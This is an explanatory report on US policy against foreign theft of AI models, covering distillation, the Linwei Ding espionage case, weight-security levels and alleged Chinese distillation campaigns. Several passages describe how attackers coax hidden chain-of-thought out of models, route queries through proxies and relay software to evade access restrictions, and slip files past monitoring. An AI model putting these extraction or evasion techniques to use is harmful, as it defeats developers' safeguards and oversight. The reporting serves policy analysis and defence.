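# US government measures against the theft of AI models by foreign actors, 2025-2026

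## What can be taken from an AI company, and by which routes

In 2026 the United States government began to treat foreign companies' copying of American AI models as a national security problem. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing actors based mostly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns against frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. He described them querying a model in bulk and training another system on the answers. Axios put the number of queries in the millions in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation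 Campaigns* (2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a bill before the House of Representatives would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. These steps add to two older policies, prosecuting employees who take trade secrets and controlling exports of the chips that train and run AI.

People in this debate use "theft" to describe an engineer who copies files, hackers who break into a network, and a customer who pays for a model's answers and then trains another model on them. They obtain quite different things, and a measure that stops one of them may do nothing to stop another.

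### What a developer owns

A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google has four kinds of asset that a rival would want. The first is the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The second is the training code and methods that produced the weights, including knowledge of which promising ideas failed. The third is the data, the texts and examples that the company collected, cleaned or paid people to write. The fourth is the model's behaviour, meaning the answers it gives to users.

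Companies can keep weights, code and data on their own servers, but they have to expose a model's behaviour because that is what they sell. Customers send queries through an application programming interface (API), which connects their software to the model, and receive its answers.

The argument that a model's answers are worth having, even without the model itself, goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which three Google researchers, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, gave distillation its name. They argued that it is more useful to think of a model's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs than as its particular weights. On that view, a second model with entirely different weights can acquire the knowledge by learning to give the same outputs.

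### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original experiments, the student learned from the probability the teacher assigned to every possible answer, not just from its final answer. The probabilities of the wrong answers turned out to be informative because they show which things the teacher treats as similar. For example, a picture of a BMW has only a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but that chance is still far larger than the chance of its being mistaken for a carrot.

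Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained the ordinary way made 146. When the researchers also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. Even when they left every 3 out of the examples used for the transfer, the smaller network recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test, once they had adjusted a single number that controlled how readily it answered "3". It had learned about threes from the small probabilities the large network assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

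A language model does the same kind of sorting one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A developer who can see all those numbers trains the student to reproduce them by making the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible. It follows van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, with the prompt and the answer written separately:

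$$L_{\text{full}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q^{\tau}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta^{\tau}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the student's weights, $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer, $t$ is a position in that answer, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The teacher's probabilities for the next token are $q$ and the student's are $p_\theta$, and the dot means "every token in the vocabulary". $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The temperature $\tau$ divides both models' raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the small ones count for more. $\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is the average over all prompts and answers, and $\sum_t$ is the sum over positions.

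An outsider can rarely do this. The method needs the teacher's full probabilities and a tokenizer (the scheme for cutting text into tokens) that teacher and student share, and the strongest teachers usually provide neither, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise notes that most frontier models do not expose their raw scores. That leaves the text, and a simpler loss:

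$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The symbols mean what they did before, except that $y$ is now always an answer the teacher wrote and $y_t$ is the token it wrote at position $t$. The loss falls as the student gives that token a higher probability. The first formula reduces to this one if the temperature is 1 and the teacher gives all its probability to the token it wrote. This formula therefore leaves out the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. Training with it is ordinary fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model on chosen examples. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard approach when a developer can reach a proprietary model such as GPT-5 or Claude only through its API. The government's accusations are mostly about this text-only kind of distillation.

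### A worked example

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) shows the whole procedure in an open academic project. Lù and Reddy used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the teacher to train a small model to carry out tasks on websites.

The researchers first had the teacher model, Gemini, write the prompts. Posing as 250 invented users, it explored six test sites, including a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service, and drew up 3,000 tasks. The teacher then attempted each task, and the researchers recorded what it saw, its reasoning and what it clicked. A second instance of Gemini filtered the attempts by judging each one against hints about what success should look like. The 2,322 attempts that passed contained 16,353 individual steps. The researchers used this data to fine-tune the student, Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model (one whose developer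 has published the weights), going through the data twice on four to eight graphics chips.

On a standard test of web tasks, the student's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%. The teacher scored 51.2%, so a modest amount of text closed about half the gap. Some of the skill was general, since the student also improved from 33.3% to 51.5% on an office platform that was not in the training data. On longer tasks that combine several steps, however, it improved only from 2.2% to 9.7%, while the teacher scored 41.6%.

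The choice of teacher model mattered more than the volume of training text. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, failed more often and its failed attempts ran longer, so it produced more training steps (22,707), but student models trained on its output did substantially worse. This gives a rival a reason to target the best model available rather than the cheapest.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

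Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they give a final answer. If the answer to a hard math problem is 42, the answer alone gives a student model only a token or two to learn from and doesn't show how to solve the problem. Including the reasoning gives it hundreds of tokens, each showing a step it might need on the next problem.

Lù and Reddy's experiment gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Reasoning made up a little over half the text in the teacher's responses. Leaving it out lowered the student's score from 41.5% to 33.6%, eliminating about three quarters of the gain from distillation. Students trained on the reasoning also learn to produce needlessly long chains of it, according to *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026).

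Companies typically hide the full chain of thought from users, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) lists several ways people try to get it. They can ask the model to show its working on difficult scientific questions, to correct a draft chain of reasoning, or to grade another model's answer and explain in detail how it arrived at the grade. The Forum is an industry body for the large developers and has an interest in the matter, but it acknowledges the difficulty that any of these requests can also come from an ordinary user.

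### Ordinary uses, and the limits of a student

Developers routinely distil models. Hinton and colleagues wanted models that needed less computing to deploy, and in one test they distilled ten speech-recognition networks into a single network that kept more than 80% of the accuracy gained by combining the ten. Companies use distillation to make small versions of their flagship models that cut costs and delays or run on a phone, and to adapt models to specialised fields such as the life sciences. AI companies and open-source groups also commonly distil other people's systems in legitimate work, according to CyberScoop, and the NSA, CISA and FBI call the technique legitimate and useful.

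The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside a company or under a permissive open licence. The distillation it calls "adversarial" often relies on covert access and often breaks the developer's terms of use. The training can be identical in both cases, and the difference is permission. Whether distillation without permission is unlawful is unsettled.

A distilled student does not fully reproduce its teacher. According to *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026), a student in the text-only setting receives only pairs of prompts and responses, not the teacher's weights, raw scores, internal states or training data. It learns well in areas the prompts covered densely and may be weak elsewhere. Part of its training goes to imitating the teacher's phrasing and tone, because the responses mix these with the teacher's decisions.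 Kratsios, of the White House, also wrote that the resulting models do not replicate the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

It is harder to say how far short of its teacher a student falls. The student in the web experiment was small. A model from the same family with three times as many parameters and no distillation training did better on the long tasks (18.9%), so some of the student's gap to the teacher comes from its size rather than the method. A company with a large base model, many chips and several teachers could probably get closer than two academics did.

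A student model trained on a teacher model's best work in a skill such as coding can learn that skill while learning little of the teacher's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as its main safety concern.

### Four routes

An insider copies files that their job already allows them to open. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Depending on their position, an insider can take design documents, code, data or, in the worst case, weights, along with what they remember. Whoever receives documents and code still needs chips, data and engineers to turn them into a working model.

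Hackers who break into a company's network can take files that no employee meant to share. The most valuable are the model's weights, because whoever has them has the model with all its abilities. A thief can run it without limits, remove its safeguards through further training, and keep using it after the owner discovers the theft. But the thief needs enough chips to run it, and lacks the methods and data to produce the next version unless those were stolen too. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), summarising a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes five China-linked groups that target AI and technology firms. They log in with stolen credentials, search internal wikis and code repositories for training data and model files, and move what they find into cloud storage they control. They also get in through vendors the target trusts. This account is second-hand, but the techniques it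 describes are common in industrial espionage.

Extraction through queries does not require entering the developer's network, although the Washington Examiner wrote of foreign entities "cracking into" American networks when it reported the April memorandum. The takers query the model through accounts. If the provider does not serve their country, they can use a proxy network, a set of accounts and resellers that pass queries on so that the provider cannot see who is asking. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe traffic that runs through the developers' own APIs, cloud companies, services that bundle many models, and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". A House committee found that much of this relies on freely available "relay" software that intercepts and reroutes requests, according to *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*, an article from ASIS,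 an association of security professionals. The takers end up with a set of prompts and answers and, after training on them, a student model. This route does not give them the weights, the training data, the full probabilities or any reasoning they failed to draw out in the answers. The provider can close the accounts, which stops further collection but does not recover answers already sent.

Buying or renting chips is not theft, because the seller gets paid and loses no secret, even when a smuggled shipment breaks export law. The buyer gets the computing power to train and run models, but no information about how any particular model works. Chips matter here because the other routes depend on them. Stolen weights are useless without machines to run them on, and the ability of a distilled model depends partly on the computing power available to train it. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation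 Attacks* urges the White House to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

### The government bodies involved

No single agency is responsible for all four routes. These are the ones that act:

- The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office; Kratsios directs it, and it issued NSTM-4.
- The NSA collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs it, along with other agencies, to work through its AI Security Center with willing companies on threat intelligence, the vetting of staff, the security of data centres and defences against malicious distillation.
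- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and private companies defend their networks and publishes warnings about current threats.
- The FBI investigates economic espionage, trade-secret theft and computer intrusions.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in the Commerce Department, runs export controls and keeps the Entity List of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled American goods or technology without a licence.
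- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also in Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance that companies mostly follow by choice.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is NIST's AI centre; it tests models and is the developers' main technical contact in government.
- The State Department deals with other governments, and the White House has told it to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings about foreign AI with allies.
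- The Treasury Department administers financial sanctions, which can freeze a foreign company's assets and bar Americans from doing business with it.
- The Justice Department, to which the FBI belongs, brings the criminal cases.

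## Theft by insiders and by break-in

Copying a company's confidential files is the clearest kind of AI theft. The main federal law against it, the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, makes it a crime to take, copy or send a trade secret without permission, or to receive one knowing it was stolen. The law applies to an employee who copies files, a hacker who breaks in to get them, and a company that knowingly buys the stolen files. Lawyers disagree about whether trade-secret law also applies to someone who only queries a model.

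Under the act, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and cannot easily discover it. The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that is careless with its files can lose the law's protection, so defence lawyers in these cases spend a lot of time examining the victim's security.

### Two offences

The act separates theft that benefits a foreign government (section 1831, economic espionage) from theft for commercial gain (section 1832, theft of trade secrets). The maximum penalties below are per count for an individual and come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

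| | Section 1831 | Section 1832 |
|---|---|---|
| What prosecutors must prove about the purpose | The defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent of one | The defendant meant someone other than the owner to profit, and intended or knew that the owner would suffer harm |
| Link to trade | None | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
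| Longest prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Largest fine | $5 million | $250,000 |

A "body" of a foreign government can be a company or university that the government substantially owns or controls, but not an ordinary private startup in Beijing. The government need not have asked for the theft or known about it. Vince Chhabria, the federal judge in the best-known AI case, ruled that section 1831 does not require foreign sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors do have to show what the defendant had in mind, which is usually much harder than showing that he copied something.

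### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

That AI case concerned Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips and the systems built around them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading material from these documents to a personal Google account on 21 May 2022, after copying it into the Notes application on his work laptop and converting the notes to PDF files.

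Google's monitoring software did not detect this method. A member of the company's security team testified that copying and pasting removed the author identifiers and folder locations the software used to flag sensitive files, according to The Wire China. By the government's count, Ding had transferred 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, by the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. Prosecutors classified 105 of the documents as trade secrets, in seven categories.

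The secrets concerned the machines used to train models and included no model weights. They described Google's own AI chip (the Tensor Processing Unit), its systems of graphics chips, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. A rival with these documents would know a good deal about how to build a facility for training frontier models.

The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. Government experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that took Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Defence expert Steve Novak found it very implausible that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

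While copying files, Ding was also looking for work in China. In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, offered him a job as chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software for running large clusters of AI chips. Google did not know about either company. In November 2023 he pitched Zhisuan at an investors' event in Beijing, where his slides included boasts about his work on Google's platform and a proposal to "replicate and upgrade" it.

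Google had two chances to catch Ding. In early December 2023, its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 files. An investigator called him, accepted his explanation that he was keeping evidence of his work, had him sign a statement that he had deleted everything, and closed the case. Ding was in China during the call, while an intern in California was scanning his badge to make him appear to be at the office. Google had a system for spotting staff whose badge and laptop were in different places, but The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch.

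Google got a second chance to detect the theft in late December 2023, when someone outside the company, whose identity is still unknown, told it about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off his access, searched his old activity logs, found the earlier uploads and went to the FBI. Agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, when he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

Prosecutors charged the former Google engineer in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they raised the total to fourteen counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each category of secret. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026 after deliberating for less than three hours. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Roman Rozhavsky, an assistant director of the FBI, called it the first conviction on AI-related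 economic espionage charges.

In June the judge refused to throw out the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and his company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August the judge overturned all seven espionage convictions and acquitted Ding on those counts, because the evidence did not show that he intended to help the Chinese government or knew that he would be.

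Prosecutors had told the jury that the thefts took place between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn, when he was meeting a state-owned company in Shanghai and applying to a government talent programme. At a hearing before the ruling, Chhabria said he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Ding had downloaded the same files again in December 2023, when he was openly seeking state-linked partners, but Chhabria did not think prosecutors had presented that download to the jury as a theft.

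The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* argued that the ruling removed the part of the case that had made it geopolitical. That is true of this verdict but may not hold for later ones. Ding's own lawyer told the judge that the government could have fixed the gap in its case with a few sentences at trial, and another prosecutor with similar facts could charge the later download. The judge also found Ding's conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports, and that kind of finding would be harder for prosecutors to overcome. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) notes that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

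On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing.

The sentence is short because federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on how much money the victim lost or the thief meant to take. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the defence asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had lost nothing and citing the judge's finding that Ding never used the documents to build a product. According to Rosen's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), Chhabria thought the guideline range of zero to six months was too low for what Ding had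 done and sentenced him above it.

### Other cases

Sentences under the same law can be much longer than Ding's. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* reports that the engineer Chenguang Gong received 46 months and a $100,000 fine for stealing technology for detecting missile launches. Because that technology was a military secret developed for the government's own use, the case is weak evidence of how courts will value AI secrets in general. But it shows that Ding's sentence reflects the facts of his case more than any limit in the law.

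The Justice Department also gave up an espionage case with a clear link to a foreign state. It had pursued Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, for about fifteen years over trade secrets for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case—With Prejudice* reports that in July 2026 the department dropped the charges against Pangang and three subsidiaries "with prejudice", which means it cannot bring them again. The case did not involve AI, but any prosecution of a state-backed Chinese AI company would face the same difficulty of getting a foreign defendant to answer in an American court.

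### What the government has done to protect laboratories

Prosecutors act after a theft, while companies are mostly responsible for preventing one. The government has so far offered companies help rather than orders.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading developers against hackers and insider threats. It also called for new technical standards so that high-security AI data centres for military and intelligence use could resist the most capable foreign states. The plan did not require companies to meet the same standards where they train or store their commercial models.

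President Trump went into more detail in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which he signed on 5 June 2026, three days after an executive order on AI security. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) treats the two as a turn away from the administration's earlier hands-off approach. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (Government Executive, 2026) describes the memorandum as an attempt to speed up the government's use of AI while making the technology harder for foreign actors to steal.

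Most of the memorandum is about getting AI into the military and intelligence agencies faster. The passage that matters most for laboratories gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. Besides the threat intelligence and staff vetting already described, the White House lists joint exercises in which friendly teams attack AI systems, security research that companies cannot do alone, and technical support similar to what defence contractors receive. The partnerships could be valuable because a company that checks a job applicant's references still has no way of knowing whether a foreign intelligence service has approached the applicant.

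The deadline fell in early October 2026. The passage on partnerships does not require the agencies to publish what they have set up, and companies can decline to take part. The memorandum orders baseline AI security practices for the "national security enterprise", meaning the military, the intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems. It also calls for a plan for high-security computing facilities for the same users.

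Congress has gone a little further through its annual defence and intelligence bills. The intelligence authorisation it passed in December 2024 gave the NSA's AI Security Center a basis in statute. The defence authorisation for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, directs the Pentagon to draw up physical and cyber security requirements for the AI systems it buys. The requirements must cover insider threats and the theft of AI systems, and the Pentagon can make them binding on suppliers by writing them into contracts. Of these measures, this is the closest to a binding security rule for AI developers, since the Commerce Department decided in May 2025 to abandon an export control on model weights.

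### Security levels for weights

Whether a laboratory is well protected depends on who is attacking it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government, identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer to get its weights. It also defines five security levels. A laboratory reaches a level if it can probably stop the corresponding kind of attacker. The examples in the last column are approximate upper limits.

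| Level | Attacker the laboratory can probably stop | What such an attack might involve |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
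| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

The steps between levels are very uneven. The assumed attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from SL2 to SL3, and again from SL4 to SL5. Nevo and colleagues thought that a developer could reach SL3 with existing measures, including keeping the weights on a few closely watched systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running a programme to detect disloyal staff. They concluded that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would require new research and probably the government's help.

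Later public assessments are limited, and much of the evidence comes from the developers. In May 2025 Anthropic announced stricter protections for its Claude Opus 4 model, including a requirement that two people approve certain kinds of access and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weights are so large, such a limit can make copying them slow enough that somebody may notice. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days. Anthropic aimed these protections at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded the most sophisticated state attackers and insiders, which puts its stated goal somewhere around SL3.

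*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, gave a lower estimate. It put its imagined leading company at SL2 in early 2026, still working towards SL3 and far from protection against states. The estimate came from informed outsiders who did not inspect any laboratory. Both assessments are more than a year and a half old, but both indicate that a determined state could probably have taken a leading company's weights in 2025, and NSPM-11 reads as if the White House thought so too.

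In the Ding case, a mid-level Google engineer copied confidential documents for almost a year, and the company learned how much he had taken only because of an outside tip. Google may well have guarded its model weights more closely than its design documents. But a limit on outgoing data would not have helped, because 14,000 pages of PDF files take up far less space than a set of weights. Some methods that protect large weight files do little to protect the knowledge needed to build the next model.

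### Where prosecution falls short

A tip exposed Ding nineteen months after his first upload, and he was sentenced more than two and a half years later. A court also cannot make anyone forget what they have read. In August 2022 the head of Rongshu asked Ding to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal document library, and asked whether there were confidentiality rules. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This overstates what a departing employee may use, since a memorised trade secret can still be a secret, but limits on using remembered information are very hard to enforce.

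The damage in Ding's case may have been small. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the files to anyone, and the FBI took his devices before he could leave. That supports the argument for quick cooperation between companies and investigators. The outcome also involved luck, since it depended on an anonymous tip and a margin of one day.

Another weakness is that the company has to prove it guarded its secret. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, that some carried no confidentiality notice, and that Google had already published part of the information in patents. The jury still convicted him. The law requires reasonable measures, and Google could point to network logging, restricted access, confidentiality agreements and staff training. A young laboratory where all employees can read every file would find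 it harder to prove that it had protected its secrets. The requirement could also be a merit of the law, because it gives companies a reason to tighten security before a theft.

Prosecution can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The Justice Department ran a "China Initiative" from 2018 to 2022, and The Wire China describes a series of mostly failed cases against American academics of Chinese origin. Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors told the jury that wanting to help China succeed was no crime, and that their case was about taking someone else's technology. The theft verdict supports them on that point. But American AI laboratories employ many Chinese-born researchers, and a policy that drives them away could lose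 the United States more knowledge than it protects.

When the thief or the beneficiary is abroad, as hackers who work for a foreign state usually are, prosecutors can often do little beyond publishing an indictment. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, provides another response by requiring economic sanctions on foreigners who take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. The government first used the act in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*, which presents sanctions as a way to reach people whom American courts cannot.

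VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that on 19 October the State Department used the act to sanction Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus had taken a seven percent stake in Zhisuan. The act does not require a link to a foreign state, so the government did not need the espionage verdict it had lost two months earlier. It also did not need to convince a jury that MiraclePlus knew about the theft. Prosecutors had themselves alleged that Ding deceived MiraclePlus by using a fake email account in the name of a Google vice president as a reference.

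The sanctions are fairly light. They bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or debt, but do not freeze the entities' assets. They hurt an investment firm that wants American money much more than they would hurt a company that raises its funds in China.

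## What the government and the companies allege, and how strong the evidence is

The public evidence on distillation is much thinner than the evidence in the case of Linwei Ding, where prosecutors had to show a jury which documents he copied and when. The distillation evidence comes from a letter to Congress, disclosures by Google and Anthropic, a White House official's post on X and an advisory by three security agencies. The accusers have kept nearly all the underlying logs and intelligence private.

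The government and the companies make four claims: that somebody queried American models in bulk, that particular Chinese companies were responsible, that those companies trained their own models on the answers, and that this copying is the "core" of their AI development. The evidence for bulk querying is good, but it gets weaker with each further claim and is poor for the last.

### What the companies disclosed

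On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the House select committee on China about DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model had shaken markets a year earlier. OpenAI complained of "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defences, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Its most specific claims were about DeepSeek's staff. According to *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid the source of queries. It also said employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. Press reports of the letter give no count of queries.

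In the same month, Google described an attack of about 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, as Lawfare reports. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, this was a single campaign to extract Gemini's chain of thought, and Google did not explicitly say who was behind it. But in Senate testimony in April, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) listed Google among three companies that had detected attacks by Chinese AI firms, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House China committee that Google had accused Chinese companies. Google may well suspect them, but the attack it described is evidence only that extraction happens and does not show who was responsible.

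The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. The company counted more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic based these attributions on IP addresses, metadata (the technical details attached to each request) and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own platforms. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and also compared the timing of the queries with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved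 nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The content of the queries also suggested that they were meant for training models. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produces chain-of-thought data in bulk. Others had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a developer can use those grades as the reward signal in reinforcement learning (training a model by scoring its attempts). Moonshot and MiniMax mostly targeted coding and the use of software tools.

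In June Anthropic added Alibaba, the developer of the Qwen models, to the companies it accuses, alleging 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. These figures appear in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 study by the Special Competitive Studies Project, another Washington think tank. The study puts Anthropic's total for the four companies at 44.8 million exchanges or more. It warns that the numbers are Anthropic's allegations, cover different periods and have not been independently checked.

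### The Kimi K3 accusation and the joint advisory

Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Moonshot described it as competitive with Anthropic's Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely on sale. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model that strong until early 2027, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026).

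Six days later Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described a "sophisticated internal platform" that let the company switch quickly between ways of reaching American models. He did not explain how the government knew this, and Moonshot did not answer a request for comment (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

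In the joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim about K3 and extended the accusation to six companies. The table summarises their findings and adds Anthropic's counts. The details for Z.AI, the maker of the GLM models, come from SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | When | American models queried | Purpose, according to the agencies | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
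|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok 4 | To train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work, writing and agentic tasks | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude (including Fable 5), GPT, Gemini, Grok Code | To train Kimi K2 and K3, with a focus on software engineering and mathematics | 3.4 million |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT-5 | To improve its models' software engineering, customer service and image creation | 28.8 million (April to June 2026) |
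| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | To improve M2's reasoning and coding | 13 million |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT-5 family | To improve Step 4's coding and agentic functions | None |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | To develop chain-of-thought reasoning | None |

Anthropic's count for Alibaba and the agencies' description of Alibaba refer to different periods, so neither confirms the other.

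### Dates that do not fit

The advisory's dates are among the few details an outsider can check, and some are wrong. The NSA, CISA and FBI say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but three of the twelve were released later. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August.

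R1 cannot account for them, since DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 and updated it once, on 28 May. Of the listed models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a "mini" version were available before the original R1. The list also omits OpenAI's o1, the best-known reasoning model on sale at the time, whose hidden reasoning people suspected DeepSeek of copying.

V3 is a better candidate because DeepSeek used that name for a whole series. The original came out in December 2024, V3.1 on 21 August 2025, an experimental V3.2 on 29 September and the finished V3.2 on 1 December. Answers from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 could have gone into V3.1, although DeepSeek would have had only about two weeks to use them. Answers from Sonnet 4.5 could have gone into the finished V3.2. The claim about training could therefore be true of later versions of V3, but only if the campaign lasted until autumn, in which case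 the agencies' "mid-2025" is a mistake.

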